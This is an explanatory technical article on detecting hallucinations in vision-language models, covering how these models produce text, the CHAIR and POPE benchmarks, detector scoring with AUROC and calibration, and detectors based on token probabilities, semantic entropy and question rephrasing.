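# Uncertainty estimation and hallucination detection in vision-language models

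## Vision-language models, their hallucinations, and how detectors are scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned documents, and draft descriptions of medical images. The replies are usually fluent, but some are false. For example, a VLM may mention a dog that is not in the photograph or give the wrong colour for a car. Researchers call such content a hallucination. Hallucinations read much like true descriptions, so a person who has not studied the image has little reason to doubt them. A growing number of papers propose methods for flagging them automatically. Most of these methods give an answer an uncertainty score, which is higher when the answer looks more likely to be wrong.

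### How a VLM produces text

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) combined them in a simple way to make LLaVA, an open model. Researchers still use its later versions to study hallucination. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how the parts process an image. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. The connector, which was a single trained matrix in the first LLaVA, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 576 converted vectors, called "visual tokens", go in front of the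 tokens of the user's question.

From that point the language model works as it would on text alone. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the chosen token joins the input for the next step. The probability of a whole answer with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is therefore a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, question, x₁, x₂) × …

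The image appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't determine how much it affects the prediction. "Fork" may get a high probability after "a plate of food with broccoli and a" whether or not there is a fork on the table. A model's language prior is what it would answer from the question and its training, without the image. The formula also shows how one error can lead to others, since an object the model invents early in a caption becomes part of the input for everything after it.

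Training can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 longer examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning. Text-only versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote those longer examples from human captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images.

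*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of open models that still use the three-part design of encoder, connector and language model. The connector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the models also add features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. Some recent models drop the encoder and feed image patches to the language model through a simple projection. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that such models needed more training compute than encoder-based ones throughout the range they measured. By extrapolation, they expect the gap to close at around 10²² arithmetic operations, well below the training compute of current flagship models, but at much more compute for captioning and for reading text in images. Detectors that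 use the encoder's output cannot be applied to models without an encoder.

Many VLMs use the image encoder from a CLIP-type model, without its text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a vector. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N possible pairings. A learned "temperature" sets how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. To classify a photograph, a user writes the candidate labels as text and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. A CLIP-type model scores matches but doesn't generate text, so it cannot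 hallucinate a sentence, though its scores can be overconfident.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is generated content that the image contradicts or does not support. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes conflict with established world knowledge. It distinguishes faithfulness errors, where the text disagrees with the image, from factuality errors, where the text disagrees with world knowledge. One of its factuality examples is a VLM that mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. The two types are hard to separate in practice, because the photograph contradicts that answer only for a viewer who can recognise the Louvre.

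The simplest kind is object hallucination, where the model mentions an object that is not in the image. In an attribute hallucination, the model gives a real object the wrong property, such as calling a blue car red. In a relation hallucination, the model identifies the objects correctly but gets the relation between them wrong, for example by saying a cat is on a table when it is under it. Models also miscount objects and misread text, such as the figure on a price tag.

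Researchers don't agree on the boundaries between these kinds of hallucination. Chen and colleagues' survey classes a wrong count as an object error, while *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as an attribute error, along with wrong size and wrong position. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset with word-level labels, treats the wrong position of one object as an attribute error and the wrong relative position of two objects as a relation error, and has a separate class for wrong descriptions of the whole scene. Two published rates of "attribute hallucination" may therefore cover different mistakes. Most work has been on object errors, which have the clearest labels. *GLSim* (2025), a detection method, focuses on them because attributes and relations lack comprehensive word-level benchmarks.

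Omissions and needless refusals are errors, but they differ from hallucinations because they assert nothing false. An omission leaves out something that is in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, point out that a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything. They cite earlier evidence that human judges care more about correctness than detail, and that blind and partially sighted users differ over which they prefer. A needless refusal is a reply such as "I cannot tell" to a question that the image answers. The distinction matters for scoring because a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

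### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues also devised the standard measure of object hallucination in captions. They called it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, and it has two versions, one per object and one per sentence:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

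Suppose a VLM writes "A man with a dog sits on a bench beside a bicycle and an umbrella", and the photograph shows everything except the umbrella. One of the five objects named is absent, so CHAIRi is 1/5, or 0.2. CHAIRs is 1, because the only caption contains an absent object. If the model then writes captions for nine more images, each naming five objects that are all present, CHAIRi over the ten captions falls to 1/50, or 0.02, and CHAIRs to 1/10.

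The measure was needed because older caption scores reward resemblance to human-written captions, and a caption can resemble those closely while describing something that isn't in the image. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but the image had no bench. CIDEr, a widely used resemblance score, gave that caption 0.87 and gave a rival caption without errors 0.54. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in training. When developers optimised a captioning model called VinVL for CIDEr, its score on unfamiliar images rose from 83.1 to 87.5, but the share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 21.2% to 32.1%.

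CHAIR scores only a fixed list of objects, because calling an object hallucinated requires knowing that it is absent from the image. This takes a set of images in which annotators looked for every listed object. MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, provides this for 80 classes. The CHAIR software splits a caption into words, makes them singular, and maps synonyms to the 80 classes, so that "player" becomes "person" and the "dog" in "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It then compares the result with the annotators' labels and with the objects named in the human captions. It leaves words outside the list out of both the numerator and the denominator, so an invented ladder does not change the score, and neither do wrong colours, counts or positions. Dai and colleagues built a list of 139 categories for a second set of images, which covers more objects but is still a fixed list.

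Word matching also makes mistakes on the words it covers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had to remove "orange" from their tests because the software kept mistaking the colour for the fruit.

Caption length is a more serious problem. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. Its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and its CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP's CHAIRs in the same test was only 3.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training on shorter instructions from public datasets, whereas LLaVA was trained on synthetic ones. That may be right, but LLaVA's captions were also more than seven times as long as InstructBLIP's, and a longer caption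 has more chances to mention an object that isn't in the image.

### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which avoids free text by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It asks six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO images, three about objects in the image and three about absent objects. POPE chooses the absent objects in one of three ways. "Random" draws any absent class, "popular" draws the absent classes most frequent in the whole dataset, and "adversarial" draws the absent classes that most often appear with the objects in the image, such as a keyboard where there is a mouse. Accuracy tends to fall from random to popular to adversarial, as one would expect if models assume that objects that usually appear together always do.

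The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). F1 can be misleadingly high for a useless model. MultiModal-GPT, an early VLM, answered yes to every adversarial question, which gave it a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. LLaVA, which answered yes 99.1% of the time, scored almost the same. F1 also penalizes omissions, such as answering no about a chair that is in the image, which are not hallucinations.

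POPE scores vary less than CHAIR scores when the prompt is reworded. Across four wordings, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for its CHAIRi. Li and colleagues also checked whether the yes-or-no answers match the models' captions. Of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered no, none appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. They ran this check only on the two models with a reasonable balance of yes and no answers, so it shows little about the others.

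POPE's questions name the object, so the test never catches a model making up something that nobody asked about. The original version asks only whether an object is in the picture. *H-POPE* (2024) adds a second tier of questions about the attributes of objects that are present, some with wrong answers taken from other objects in the same picture.

The labels have errors too. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) had two people re-label all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the official yes answers should have been no, and that another 13.8% were ambiguous (for example, whether a teddy bear counts as a bear). Among the official no answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Correcting the labels moved one model, InternVL2.5-26B, from first place to tenth of seventeen on average F1. Many models already got over 90% of both the yes and the no questions right, so small labelling errors were enough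 to change the ranking.

### Scoring a detector

CHAIR and POPE grade a model. Grading a detector also requires checking whether its uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones, after a person or a program has marked each answer. In the made-up example of ten answers below, confidence is the method's estimate of the probability that an answer is right, and the uncertainty score is one minus the confidence.

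| Answer | Confidence | Uncertainty score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | right |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | right |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | right |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | right |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.24 | right |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.28 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | right |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.36 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Answer 3 scores higher than two of the right answers, answer 7 scores higher than five, and answers 9 and 10 each score higher than all six. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average,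 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Answers 1 to 5 have a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.14. Answers 6 to 10 have a mean confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.28. The two groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.21. The result depends on the grouping, and if each answer were its own group, the ECE would be 0.37.

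A good score on one measure does not imply a good score on the other. Subtracting 0.21 from every confidence in the table lowers the ECE for the same two groups to 0.07 but leaves AUROC at 0.79, because the order of the answers does not change. A method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, since six in ten are right, but an AUROC of 0.5, since identical confidences cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

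Coverage is the share of questions a system answers when it answers only if its uncertainty is low enough, and risk is its error rate on those answers. With no threshold, coverage is 1 and risk is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.10, the system gives answers 1 to 5, for a coverage of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2. A stricter threshold can increase risk. At 0.06 only three answers remain, and risk rises to a third because answer 3 is wrong. Detection is hard because of false statements like this one, which the model produces with high confidence.

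A simple rule can also reach a good AUROC. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested seven detectors on six VLMs, using CHAIR labels on captions of 5,000 images. They compared the detectors with a rule that ignores both the image and the meaning of the words, and treats an object as more suspect the later it appears in the caption. This rule reached an average AUROC of 0.797, and the best detector reached 0.813. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged words are really hallucinated and is stricter when errors are rare. Between 15% and 26% of the object mentions were hallucinated, depending on the model. On this measure the position rule averaged 0.455 and the best detector 0.504, against 0.214 for guessing. AUROC also varies with the kind of error. In *HALP* (2026), a study of small classifiers trained on VLMs' internal activity, the average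 AUROC was 0.878 for object errors and 0.804 for attribute errors, so a result on objects alone probably overstates how well a detector would do on mixed text.

### Where to look for the error

Researchers disagree about where to look for signs of error. Many use the model's output: the probabilities of its words, the spread of meanings when it answers the same question several times, or the confidence level it states when asked. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) divides uncertainty methods along these lines and adds a family that alters the image or the question and measures how the answers change. The argument for altering the image is that a strong language prior can produce a confident answer that doesn't depend on the image, and the output alone would not reveal this. One objection is that some correct answers also barely depend on the image.

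Another group of detectors uses hidden states, the vectors that pass between the layers of the model. This takes little extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems do not have. Chen, Yang and colleagues raise the deeper concern that such a detector may rely on the same signals that produced the hallucination. The alternative is to check the model's text against the image with an object detector or a second model, but the check is then limited by what that checker can recognize.

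The dispute rests on the factual question of whether a model that has written something false still contains the information that would correct it. If it does, a good enough method could recover that information from the model's output or hidden states. If the encoder lost the relevant detail before the language model started writing, no later step can recover it. A detector could at best detect that the detail is missing, and only an outside check could supply it.

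## Reading doubt from the model's word probabilities

The simplest detectors directly use the probabilities that a VLM assigns to possible next tokens. The reasoning is that when an image clearly shows a dog, the model puts most of its probability on "dog". When it makes up an object, many objects would fit about equally well, so the probability spreads over them. A low probability or a wide spread is then a warning sign. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that this takes little computation. Next-token probabilities (NTPs) are a by-product of generation, so a detector can check a statement while the VLM is still writing, without running a second large model.

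### From probabilities to a score

Let p(xᵢ) be the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at step i. The commonest score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is zero for a probability of 1 and grows as the probability shrinks:

NLL(xᵢ) = −log p(xᵢ)

Token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at that step:

Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

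Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose a VLM writes "A dog sleeps beside a vase" about a photograph that shows a dog but no vase. The probabilities below are made up, each word counts as one token, and the logarithms are natural.

| Word | Probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| sleeps | 0.40 | 0.92 |
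| beside | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| a | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| vase | 0.30 | 1.20 |

If "cat" and "child" share the remaining probability at the second step, with 0.05 each, the entropy there is 0.39. If the alternatives to "vase" are "lamp" and "plant" at 0.25 each and "chair" at 0.20, the entropy at the last step is 1.38. By both NLL and entropy, "vase" is more doubtful than "dog". The two scores diverge when the model picks an unlikely token. Had it picked "cat" instead of "dog", the NLL would have been 3.00, but the entropy would still have been 0.39, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all the options at a step, not on which one is chosen.

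Some object names take several tokens. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) scores only the first token, while other methods add up the log probabilities of all the tokens.

Scoring a whole sentence requires a way to combine the token scores. *VIB-Probe* (2026) averages the NLL or the entropy over all tokens. The mean NLL of the caption above is 0.58. If the last word were "lamp" instead of "vase", with a probability of 0.90 and a real lamp in the photograph, the mean would be 0.40. In a caption ten times as long, the same swap would change the mean by only 0.02. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution and gives 1.20 for the vase caption and 0.92 for the lamp caption. But the 0.92 comes from "sleeps", which is correct and has a low probability only because "lies" and "rests" are also plausible. Long captions contain many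 words like that, so their maximum tends to be high even without an error.

### Early evidence from captions

The idea predates today's VLMs. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested it on four image-captioning models trained on MSCOCO. They split the entropy sum into a part over words that suit the image and a part over words that don't. Uncertainty between "sofa" and "couch" adds only to the first part. The second part is the one related to hallucination, since a model that almost never writes false words must give them almost no probability. They could not prove that more entropy always means more hallucination, so they measured the relationship.

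In all four models, the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy. Xiao and Wang also labelled verbs by hand. In the captioner built on a transformer (the architecture of current language models), 3% of the verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less were wrong, compared with 44% of those above 4.0. In the other three models, the share rose from zero to between 22% and 31%. There were exceptions, such as when one model correctly wrote "motorcycle" with an entropy of 4.80, apparently because vines covered the motorcycle.

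Xiao and Wang then compared how well two kinds of uncertainty track hallucination. If three copies of a model choose among three words and every copy gives each word a third of the probability, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it lies in the data. If each copy instead gives 0.98 to a different word, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it concerns the model's weights. Averaging the copies gives each word a third in both cases, so total entropy cannot distinguish them. To measure the epistemic part, Xiao and Wang trained five versions of each model and subtracted the average entropy of the individual versions from the entropy of their averaged prediction. The epistemic part correlated with hallucination better than the aleatoric part in all four models, but the correlations were weak, at 0.27 to 0.36 against 0.13 to 0.30. Training five versions of a modern VLM would also take far more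 computation than reading probabilities it has already computed.

When Xiao and Wang changed the search procedure to penalize epistemic uncertainty, the share of invented objects in one model's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned 11% fewer objects. A heavy penalty on aleatoric uncertainty turned 28% of the captions into generic text, such as a statement that there was no image to describe.

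Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, brought the idea to VLMs with a method called LURE. They linked object hallucination to three factors:

- **Co-occurrence.** Hallucinated objects tend to be ones that often appear in descriptions alongside the other objects in the caption. As printed, their score sums only over hallucinated objects, which makes it zero for any clean caption, so the comparison with clean captions is hard to interpret.
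- **Uncertainty.** They defined this as the NLL of the object's token. Most hallucinated objects had a high NLL, and real objects more often had a low one.
- **Position.** Hallucinated objects cluster towards the end of a description. Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors and uncertainty accumulate as the text grows.

LURE replaces every object that has a high NLL or comes late in the caption with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". A second VLM, trained on captions that GPT-3.5 had deliberately corrupted, then uses the image to rewrite the caption. On MiniGPT-4, this cut CHAIRs (the share of captions with an invented object) from 26.8% to 19.7%. Without the uncertainty factor it was 21.2%, without position 22.3%, and without co-occurrence 22.6%, so uncertainty helped, but less than the other two factors on this measure.

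A related pattern appears in diffusion VLMs, which start with blank text and fill in its positions over many steps, in no fixed order. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model captioning a kitchen scene. The model chose "person", "stirring" and "noodles" with high probability within the first 31 of 128 steps. In the last two steps, it added a bowl, a cup and a vase, with probabilities near zero, though none were in the image. The evidence is a few selected examples, and the paper says only that late, low-probability words may be a general sign of hallucination.

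### MetaToken: a classifier on 42 features

Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024), in *MetaToken*, replaced LURE's fixed thresholds with a small trained classifier. For each object in a caption, they computed 42 numbers:

- the object's relative position in the caption, and how many times the caption mentions it;
- the average attention from the object's first token to the image tokens, for each of the model's 32 attention heads (the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones);
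- the log probability of the object's name, the running total of log probabilities from the start of the caption to the object, and a version of that total adjusted for length;
- the entropy, and the variance of the log probabilities over the vocabulary;
- one minus the top probability, that same number plus the second-highest probability, and the gap in log probability between the likeliest token and the one the model wrote.

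They generated 5,000 captions per model on MSCOCO and on BDD100K, a collection of street scenes, and labelled the objects with CHAIR. They trained logistic regression and gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees) on 80% of the captions and tested them on the rest, over ten random splits. The table gives the AUROC of gradient boosting using log probability alone, entropy alone, or all 42 features.

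| Model | Images | Log probability | Entropy | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | MSCOCO | 0.732 | 0.662 | 0.899 |
| mPLUG-Owl | MSCOCO | 0.719 | 0.683 | 0.889 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MSCOCO | 0.670 | 0.632 | 0.897 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MSCOCO | 0.707 | 0.646 | 0.910 |
| InstructBLIP | BDD100K | 0.636 | 0.567 | 0.888 |
| mPLUG-Owl | BDD100K | 0.634 | 0.605 | 0.874 |
| MiniGPT-4 | BDD100K | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.921 |
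| LLaVA-1.5 | BDD100K | 0.612 | 0.579 | 0.896 |

Computing the features took about 0.07 seconds per image, and the calibration error was between 0.8% and 2.0%. The classifiers were trained and tested on captions from the same model and image collection, which is the easiest case for calibration.

This only partly supports the view that a model's doubt reveals its errors. When Fieback and colleagues ranked the features by how early a sparse regression selected them, the number of mentions came first and attention to the image second, and neither is a probability. The running total of log probabilities came third, the object's own log probability fourth and entropy seventh. The running total also falls with every word, so it partly measures how late an object appears. This may be why relative position ranked last, although a rule based only on position did well in the tests by Chen, Yang and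 colleagues. *HaloProbe* (2026), a later detector, handles the two effects separately, using one small network to score each token and then another, whose only inputs are position and repetition, to adjust the result.

Fieback and colleagues also replaced LURE's thresholds with MetaToken. On InstructBLIP, LURE's original rule wrongly flagged 42.2% of the real objects, and rewriting the captions slightly raised the rate of invented objects, from 10.4% to 10.9%. With MetaToken set to catch 70% of the hallucinations, false alarms fell to 9.4% and invented objects to 9.8%. On mPLUG-Owl, which hallucinated far more, flagging every object worked best and cut the rate from 30.2% to 12.1%. Much of this gain came from using a better model to rewrite the captions, so a fall in CHAIR after rewriting is weak evidence of the detector's quality.

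### Probabilities with and without the image

Azachi and colleagues tested word probabilities without the attention, position and repetition features that MetaToken uses, and they covered a wider range of errors. They collected 350 LLaVA image descriptions that each contained at least one hallucination, and wrote four short statements from each description. Annotators marked 42.9% of the 1,400 statements as false, counting wrong attributes and relations as well as invented objects.

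For each statement, they took the probabilities of the tokens in the matching part of the description. They summarized these by their mean and standard deviation, the means of their logarithms and exponentials, and the strongest frequencies in the sequence. They also fed the finished description back into the same model without the image or the instruction and recorded each token's probability. The two sets of probabilities had an average rank correlation of 0.74, so much of the model's apparent certainty about the image comes from how predictable the wording is.

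Logistic regression on the first set reached an AUROC of 0.606, and adding the text-only set raised it to 0.615, a difference within the margin of error. LLaVA did slightly better, at 0.632, when asked directly whether each statement was correct. PaliGemma, a separate VLM, reached 0.757. Azachi and colleagues describe their classifiers as comparable to strong VLMs, but that holds for LLaVA and not for PaliGemma. Combining the probabilities with LLaVA's own judgement through logistic regression raised its AUROC to 0.651, but adding them to PaliGemma's judgement made almost no difference.

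The drop from MetaToken's 0.9 to about 0.6 probably occurred because the statements included errors that are harder to detect than invented objects, the training set had only 1,000 examples, and averaging over a clause dilutes the signal from a single wrong word.

### Low probability without error, and error with high probability

The most common objection to using entropy to detect errors is that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A model may split its probability between "sleeps" and "rests", or between "beside" and "near", which raises entropy without any error. Entropy also varies with nearby words and the sampling temperature. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) found that nouns after "The" had much lower entropy than nouns after other articles, so a single threshold would treat the same noun differently depending on the word before it.

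Defenders of word-probability scores reply that a detector should score only the words that matter, as LURE and MetaToken do with objects. This removes most of the noise from function words, but it needs a list of objects or a parser, and it leaves out verbs and relations. Even for objects, the raw scores now serve mainly as baselines. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) tested entropy, top probability and two similar scores on objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 1,000 images, and found that an attention-based score did better than all four. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent detectors gain substantially from using visual information.

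Errors with high probability are harder to detect this way. As *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) points out, the language prior can give an unsupported claim a high probability. If a model writes "fork" after "broccoli and a" with a probability of 0.95, the NLL is 0.05, so the absent fork gets a lower uncertainty score than the real dog in the table above. Xiao and Wang accept that a very confident model can still hallucinate. An AUROC of 0.7 for log probability, roughly MetaToken's figure on MSCOCO, means that if we pair a real object with an invented one, the real object has the lower probability in three out of ten pairs.

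*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result. On captions of 50 MSCOCO images, entropy had an AUROC of 0.380 and top probability 0.401, while a score based on how much the image raises a token's probability reached 0.588. In this small test, hallucinated tokens usually had lower entropy than the others, contrary to the view that high entropy signals hallucination. Reversing the entropy score would have given 0.620. But only about 1.2% of the tokens were hallucinated, which suggests that the comparison included every token in the caption and not only the objects. Much of the reversal may therefore come from harmless verbs and function words, and it doesn't show that invented objects get higher probabilities than real ones.

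The remaining option is to combine the probabilities with other evidence, as MetaToken does, or to subtract the probabilities the model gives when it sees only the text. In Azachi and colleagues' tests, subtraction was the best way to combine the two raw sets of probabilities, though it did worse than their summary statistics. Both methods use information from outside the original distribution. Detecting confident errors requires this, because if a model gives the same probabilities when it writes a real object and when it writes an invented one, no formula applied to those probabilities can separate them.

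## Sampling several answers and comparing their meaning

A VLM usually picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times can produce ten different replies. Another group of detectors measures how much those replies agree. The reasoning is that the model almost always gives the same answer when the image makes the answer clear, and gives varying answers when it doesn't. These methods need only the text of the replies, so they also work on commercial systems that hide their probabilities. They also avoid the paraphrase problem that affects word probabilities, because they count two wordings of one answer as agreement.

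### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for text-only models in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a detector of false answers. Suppose a user shows a VLM a photograph of a small brown bird and asks what kind of bird it is. The procedure has four steps:

1. The software gets the answer it will show the user at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model choose its likeliest words. Suppose the answer is "a sparrow".
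2. It asks the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1, so that the model draws words in proportion to their probabilities.
3. It groups the ten answers by meaning. A language-inference model reads two answers and judges whether the first entails the second and whether the second entails the first. The answers share a group only if both hold.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups.

"It's a sparrow" and "The bird is a sparrow" entail each other, so they go together. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because "a sparrow" and "a finch" both entail "a bird", and a single vague reply could then pull every answer into one group. If p(C) is the probability of group C, the score is:

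SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C), summed over the groups

Suppose six of the ten answers mean "sparrow", three mean "finch" and one means "wren".

| Group | Answers | p(C) | −p(C) log p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| finch | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| wren | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The sum is 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and ten answers with ten meanings would score 2.30. If all ten answers were worded differently, comparing their exact wording would also give 2.30, even though six of them agree in meaning.

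Semantic entropy gives each question one score, regardless of which answer the model shows. If the model had shown the user "a wren", the score would still be 0.90. Other consistency methods count how many samples agree with the answer shown, which here gives six in ten for "sparrow" and one in ten for "wren".

The table uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. With access to the model, the software can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The choice seems to make little difference. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports both versions for two large text-only models on five sets of questions, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01. The sample size matters more, because an answer with a probability of 10% has about a 35% chance of never appearing in ten draws.

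### Graded similarity instead of groups

Semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each entails the other. "Granny Smith" entails "apple", but "apple" does not entail "Granny Smith", so semantic entropy separates them as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Kernel language entropy, a method from Nikitin and colleagues, uses degrees of similarity instead of groups.

Their software first gives each pair of answers a weight. It adds 1 for each direction in which one answer entails the other, 0.5 for each direction in which the relation is neutral, and nothing for a contradiction. It then treats the answers as points in a network and calculates how much heat would flow from one point to another in a fixed time, with more heat passing along heavier links. The result is a table of similarities, scaled so that the entries on its diagonal add up to 1. The score is the von Neumann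 entropy of this table, a measure from quantum physics:

KLE = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

The λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, which also add up to 1. Many similar answers produce one large eigenvalue and a low score. If a model gives only two answers, with a similarity s between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If "apple" and "house" have a similarity of 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 0.69. If "apple" and "Granny Smith" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 0.33. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

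Semantic entropy is a special case of this method. If the table for the ten bird answers has 0.1 on the diagonal and for every pair in the same group, and 0 elsewhere, its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score is again 0.90. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping, there is a table that gives the same score as semantic entropy.

They tested the method on 60 combinations of text-only models and question sets, and it beat semantic entropy in most of them. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions. For Falcon 40B on questions people had typed into Google, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.76, which is within the margin of error. In four of the five question sets, the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because they made the questions too easy. The models therefore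 answered from memory, whereas a VLM is given the image.

Graded similarity can also make the opposite error, treating two wordings of one answer as a partial disagreement. As a compromise, *Visual Semantic Entropy* groups the answers first, picks one representative from each group, and adds up the distances between representatives, weighted by group size. On unaltered images, this raised AUROC over ordinary semantic entropy by only about 0.01 on each of three VLMs. *HEDGE* (2025) compares grouping answers by entailment with grouping them by the similarity of their vector representations.

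### Rephrasing the question

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, varied the question instead of sampling words at random. They wanted a method for systems that return only an answer, so they used a second, small model to generate new questions. This model receives the image and the VLM's answer, but not the original question. It writes five questions that should lead to that answer, the VLM answers each of them, and the consistency score is the share of the five replies that match the first answer. For example, if a VLM answers "bicycle" when asked what some boys are pushing up a ramp, the generator writes "what is the boy riding on?", and a reply of "bicycle" counts as a match. The VLMs in these tests chose from a fixed list of common answers, so the method could compare words directly without an entailment model.

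Many of the new questions are not true rephrasings. For a surfing photograph and the answer "water", the generator produced "where is the surfboard?" Khan and Fu argue that this doesn't matter as long as the new question should have the same answer. The generator also produces questions for false answers. Given "unicorns" and a surfing photograph, it produced "what animals are in the water?" That question can still expose the error, because a VLM that uses the photograph is unlikely to answer "unicorns" again.

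They tested two VLMs of about 200 million parameters, BLIP and ALBEF, and one of 11 billion, BLIP-2. The questions came from three sets: VQAv2, which resembles the models' training data; OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge; and AdVQA, which people wrote to make models fail. On VQAv2, dropping the 40% of answers in which BLIP was least confident left almost no errors. On the other two sets, about 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong after dropping the least confident half.

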